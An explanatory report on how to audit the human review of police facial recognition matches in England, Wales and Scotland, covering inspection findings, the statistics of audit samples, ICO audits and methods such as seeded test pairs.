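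It takes a few seconds to record the first reviewer's answer before any discussion, and nobody can reconstruct that answer afterwards. If the file shows only that two officers agreed, an auditor cannot tell whether they reached the same view separately or one persuaded the other.

Some forces lack even the first item in the table. Big Brother Watch reads the inspection report as showing that police do not log how they use retrospective searches, so someone could become a suspect without a documented reason. Better records are feasible, since the inspectors singled out FaceReveal, West Yorkshire Police's software for managing and analysing searches, as effective.

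### Why arrests and complaints do not give an error rate

Suppose two police forces each wrongly arrest five people in a year. In the first, the software produced 1,000 false matches and the reviewers accepted five, or 0.5 per cent. In the second, it produced 25 and the reviewers accepted five, or 20 per cent. The second force's reviewers are far worse, but an auditor can't tell that from the number of wrongful arrests without also knowing how many false matches the reviewers rejected.

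Lawful arrests are no better as a measure of whether the checks work, because not everyone on a watchlist is wanted for arrest. According to POST, the Metropolitan Police classed 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 as true, but the alerts led to only 962 arrests.

Police sometimes cite the absence of known mistakes. Computer Weekly reports a police claim that live face recognition in South Wales had led to no wrongful arrest, and to no false alerts for years. This would be strong evidence about both the software and the reviewers if officers confirmed the identity of everyone the system flagged. If they confirmed only the people they stopped, we would learn little about the alerts they rejected. If the software produced no false alerts, the officers had none to catch, so their record cannot show that they would have caught one.

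People can complain about a wrong match only if they know about it. Someone questioned at home may not learn that officers came because of a face search. Even someone who is wrongly arrested may not complain, because they would rather forget the matter or don't trust the police to investigate it. Complaints can therefore rise because reviewers got worse or because police began telling people about the searches.

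Police often never find out whether a rejected match was correct. After a rejected live alert, the passer-by walks on, and police have no good reason to stop someone just to test their reviewer. After a retrospective search, the investigator does not contact the candidates whom the reviewer ruled out. If police later solve the case with fingerprints or a confession, they can check whether the culprit was on the candidate list and what the reviewer said about him. Forces should do this whenever they can, but solved cases are not typical and may have had better pictures to begin with.

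Assuming that every rejection was right makes reviewers look better than they are. In the earlier example of 1,000 false and 1,000 true matches, the reviewer accepted 210 of the false ones and rejected 330 of the true ones. An auditor who treats all 1,120 rejections as correct would calculate a false acceptance rate of 210 in 1,330, or 16 per cent, when the real rate is 21 per cent. The auditor would also overlook the 330 true matches that the reviewer wrongly rejected.

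The 31-day limit on keeping false live alerts gives an auditor little time to re-check them. A force can stay within the limit by re-checking a sample of rejected alerts within the month and then keeping only the answers and the scores.

### The inspection of November 2026

Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood commissioned the inspection in November 2025. In March and April 2026, the inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces: the Metropolitan Police, the British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. Their report, *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, appeared a year after the inspection was commissioned and contains 16 recommendations.

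The inspectors reported 291,341 facial recognition searches in the year to March 2026, 74 per cent of which returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Biometric Update puts the total at more than 300,000 a year. Two forces made over 25,000 requests each, while several made fewer than 1,000. On CaraComp's figures, reviewers had possible matches to check in about 216,000 searches, but the figures do not show how often the right person was among those matches.

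Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which relays Guardian coverage, reports that inspectors found some investigators treating facial recognition results as evidence and others acting on a possible match without first looking hard enough for other evidence. The inspectors also found a small number of cases of over-reliance, but no one can work out a rate from these without knowing how many files the inspectors read and how they chose them. Reading more files might not have helped where officers had not recorded their enquiries.

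The inspectors' explanation for the cases was that experienced investigators generally knew they had to corroborate a match, while less experienced ones often did not. Biometric Update adds that less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches, and that most guidance and training is for the operators who run them. The people who most often have to decide what to do about a match are therefore the least prepared to do so.

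Most of the recommendations concern governance, national standards, supervision and training. By the end of June 2027, every force should have a policy on retrospective searches, the College of Policing should have reviewed the training, and officials should have reviewed the audit requirements. By the end of 2027, the National Police Chiefs' Council should specify what management information forces must collect. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the council's lead for the Police National Database, said work was already under way in these areas, according to LBC.

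Forces must already audit 1 per cent of their search records. The inspection report gives the council's figures on whether they do.

| What the force had done | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1 per cent | 10 |
| Not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Appointed an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

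Twelve of the 43 forces complied, including ten that audited more than the required 1 per cent. The other 31 had not shown that they met the requirement. Some of the 22 that reported no audit may have done one, so the number that did a proper audit lies between 12 and 34. An auditor without access to the database presumably could not compare the pictures.

These figures measure whether forces carried out audits, not what the auditors found. The auditors did notice one kind of mistake. Bot Mutiny reports that some users had uploaded probe images that were blurred or showed several faces. An auditor can see this without knowing who committed the crime.

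### A survey that one user in eight answered

Alongside the inspection, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year, and about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for identification evidence.

The 779 respondents were 13 per cent of the roughly 6,000 eligible users, so about 5,200 did not answer. If the respondents were a random sample, the estimate of one third would be accurate to about three percentage points. But people who answer a survey about face recognition may use it more than others, or care more about it. The share of all eligible users who were wrong or unsure could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if every non-respondent knew the right answer, to 91 per cent, if none did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey results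 are not enough to determine where the true figure lies between them.

The survey is still useful evidence of a training problem, because at least about 260 respondents with access to the database did not know a basic rule about its results. It does not measure how well anyone compares faces, and a user may be good or bad at that whether or not they know the rule.

### What ten clean files prove

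A force that runs 1,000 searches a year and audits 1 per cent of them checks ten files. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, the force may report an error rate of zero, but ten files are far too few to support that figure.

If a share *r* of all the force's files contain an error, the chance that ten files picked at random are all free of errors is (1 − *r*)^10. With an error rate of 5 per cent, this happens 60 per cent of the time, so the audit would usually miss the problem. To find the highest error rate that the audit leaves open, statisticians ask which rate would produce ten clean files only one time in 20:

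(1 − *r*)^10 = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a check of ten files finds no errors, up to 26 per cent of all the files could still contain errors, at 95 per cent confidence. The same calculation gives the limits for larger samples.

| Files read, with no error found | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

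The number of files checked matters much more than the percentage of the total. Under the 1 per cent rule, the two busiest forces would each read at least 250 files, enough to draw a meaningful conclusion. A force with 1,000 searches would have to read about 260 of them, more than a quarter, to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. A flat percentage therefore gives the weakest check to the forces that search least often, whose staff also get the least practice.

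One per cent of the 300,000 searches nationally is 3,000 files. If the auditors found no errors in them, the national error rate would probably be below 0.1 per cent, provided that the forces picked the files at random and the auditors judged them correctly.

Neither condition is easy to meet. If the unit that runs the searches also chooses the files, it may choose the tidy ones. Unlogged searches cannot appear in the sample, and officers who do not log their searches may be careless in other ways too. Auditors who look at the same two pictures as the reviewer will also make some of the same mistakes. In the earlier example where some pairs are much harder than others, a second person accepts about 45 per cent of the false matches that the first accepted. An auditor like that would catch only about 55 per cent of the errors, and the national limit would rise from 0.1 to about 0.18 per cent.

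A national sample with no mistakes in it could also miss a force that makes many. If a force with 1,000 searches made a mistake in 200 of them, those mistakes would be less than 0.07 per cent of searches nationally. The force's own ten files would include at least one mistake most of the time, but about one time in nine they would include none.

An audit that found no wrongful arrests in 3,000 files could not rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean 300 wrongful arrests a year across 300,000 searches. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. The limit is loose because most of the sampled files come from searches that led to no arrest.

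Auditors can do better by choosing files according to what happened after the search. If 40 of a force's 1,000 searches led to an arrest, ten files picked at random would include none of those arrests about two times in three. Reading all 40 arrest files takes four times as long as reading ten, but covers every arrest. Auditors can then take separate random samples of searches where the reviewer accepted a match but police arrested nobody, and of searches where the reviewer rejected every candidate. To estimate an overall rate, they have to weight each group by its share of all searches, or the arrests will count for too much.

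### What a data protection audit tests

The ICO, the data protection regulator, also audited police face recognition to find out whether forces handle personal data lawfully. The auditors read policies and procedures, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

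The first five audits, one of which covered South Wales and Gwent together, produced 107 recommendations. The forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. The audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November 2026 and added 29, compared with an average of 21 for the earlier audits. The number of recommendations is a poor measure of a force's performance, because a large force with several systems gives auditors more to comment on.

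West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester Police were both rated "reasonable" for live face recognition. For retrospective searches, West Yorkshire was again rated "reasonable", but Greater Manchester only "limited", because it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined staff roles. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the audit of Leicestershire Police covered only retrospective searches because the force was not using live cameras at the time.

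The headline in Biometric Update is somewhat more favourable than the regulator's conclusion. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* credits forces with identifying a lawful basis, limiting the data they use in live operations and having procedures for reporting breaches. It also describes inconsistent compliance across the forces and says "significant improvements are still needed". Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that in August the ICO collected its lessons in a document for all forces.

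The auditors checked whether a force had written rules, assigned responsibility and kept records. They did not test reviewers on pairs of photographs with known answers, so a "reasonable" rating does not measure how well reviewers compare faces. A force could pass such an audit even if its reviewers accepted one false match in five, and Greater Manchester's reviewers might be excellent despite the missing policy.

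The ICO's audits help make measurement possible. The ICO wants forces to set image quality standards, check accuracy regularly, log every use of the technology and run internal audits. If forces comply, later auditors will have records to sample.

Outsiders can do little to check the ICO's conclusions, because it publishes only executive summaries of the audits. Computer Weekly asked how South Wales Police choose watchlist images and how the ICO knew that these did not include unlawfully held custody photographs, but the ICO did not reply.

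A low error rate still needs scrutiny, as Essex shows. The police force's data protection assessment reported one false match in 383,000 scans. That rate is per face scanned, not per alert, and it does not show whether the system missed more people from one group than from another. Before the ICO arrived, the force had already paused its live deployments because it had identified possible accuracy and bias risks.

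### Two ways of auditing from outside

Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, and partner organisations reviewed retrospective facial searches in 2025. Their *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* combined interviews and visits at Police Scotland with a count of searches in 2023–24 and comparative figures for the Police National Database.

Comparing search numbers is an easy way to decide where to look more closely. If one force searches 20 times as often as a neighbour of similar size, or its reviewers accept twice as many candidates, an auditor can ask why. The numbers alone do not show which force is making mistakes, since the busier one may have more cameras.

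According to Computer Weekly, the reviewers could not judge whether the searches were reliable or fair, because nobody had carried out audits or performance assessments. The custody photographs also lack a proper audit. Plastow wrote that the database held "hundreds of thousands" of illegally retained images, while Fraser Sampson, then the commissioner for England and Wales, had estimated in 2023 that there were probably several million. Both officials had access to the police, yet their figures differ about tenfold, so neither can have had a proper count. The illegally retained images are also among the easier things to audit, because the date and outcome of each arrest should be on file.

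The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy in Cambridge designed an audit to help people with no access to police files judge whether police use of live, retrospective and mobile face recognition is ethical and legal. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) draws on existing research and on comments from academics, officials and civil society.

Such an audit can establish whether a force has published its policy, test results and figures, and whether these meet a given standard. Auditors can also consider whether police should use the technology in that way, which those checking files take for granted. The audit cannot show what a reviewer did on a particular occasion. If a force publishes nothing about its reviewers' accuracy, an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewers perform badly or the force has never tested them, but either would be a good reason to press the force for an answer.

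### Which method finds which mistakes

Four methods could tell a force or its overseers something about the human check itself.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File audit | Unusable probe images, missing records, arrests without corroboration | A wrong match with good paperwork |
| Seeded test pairs | How often reviewers accept false pairs and reject true ones | What investigators do with an accepted match |
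| Independent re-review of real pairs | Careless and borderline decisions, including wrong rejections | Lookalikes that fool both people |
| Published deployment logs | Known false alerts, and changes over time | Errors that nobody discovered |

A file audit would have been useful in Kimberlee Williams's case, because an auditor could have seen that the detective had only compared photographs without knowing whether she was the woman at the bank. Jalil Richardson's file contained identifications by two confident witnesses, so an auditor would have had to know that a line-up built around the software's candidate does not count as corroboration. File audits therefore need a written definition of independent evidence so that all auditors apply the same one.

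Seeded pairs, the known test images that a force mixes in with real matches, are the only one of the four that gives the true answer every time. If the Met's officers saw 210 false pairs in a year and accepted 44, the estimated false acceptance rate would be 21 per cent, and the real rate would probably lie between 16 and 27 per cent. That is precise enough to judge the unit as a whole. But if 30 officers shared the pairs equally, each would see only seven, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an officer is reliable.

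A force can also use such pairs to test its own procedure. It can show reviewers the software's score for a randomly chosen half of the pairs and hide it for the other half. A higher false acceptance rate when the score is shown would show that it sways the reviewers. Volunteers photographed in good light are easier to compare than a thief filmed by a shop's ceiling camera, so for the results to be reliable, the force should degrade the test images until they resemble its usual ones.

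Re-review avoids this problem by using real pictures, but the correct answers aren't known. A second person judges a mixture of accepted and rejected pairs without knowing what the first decided. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they give opposite answers on 20 per cent of pairs, their average error rate must be at least 10 per cent, and it is probably higher because some of the answers they agree on will also be wrong. A force can learn this without contacting anybody in the photographs. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since both reviewers may have accepted the same lookalike.

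Publishing deployment logs costs almost nothing and lets people outside the police do the calculations themselves. The Met's log showed that officers had spoken to six of the ten people wrongly flagged in a year. A log that counted only mistaken stops, or only mistaken arrests, would have hidden this. Forces should publish the number of false alerts before and after the human check, and the number of alerts that nobody resolved.

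A small force could manage a mixture of methods. It might read all 40 files that led to an arrest, show its reviewers 200 seeded pairs and have someone re-review 100 real ones. At five minutes per comparison, the 300 pairs would take 25 hours a year. Forces could pool their results to assess the rarer errors.

Officials are due to review the audit requirements by June 2027 and could add something like this to them. They could require the sample to include every arrest and set a minimum number of files for small forces. Someone outside the force should repeat part of the work. The independent watchdog promised in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) could do that, but it would need access to the pictures as well as the policies.
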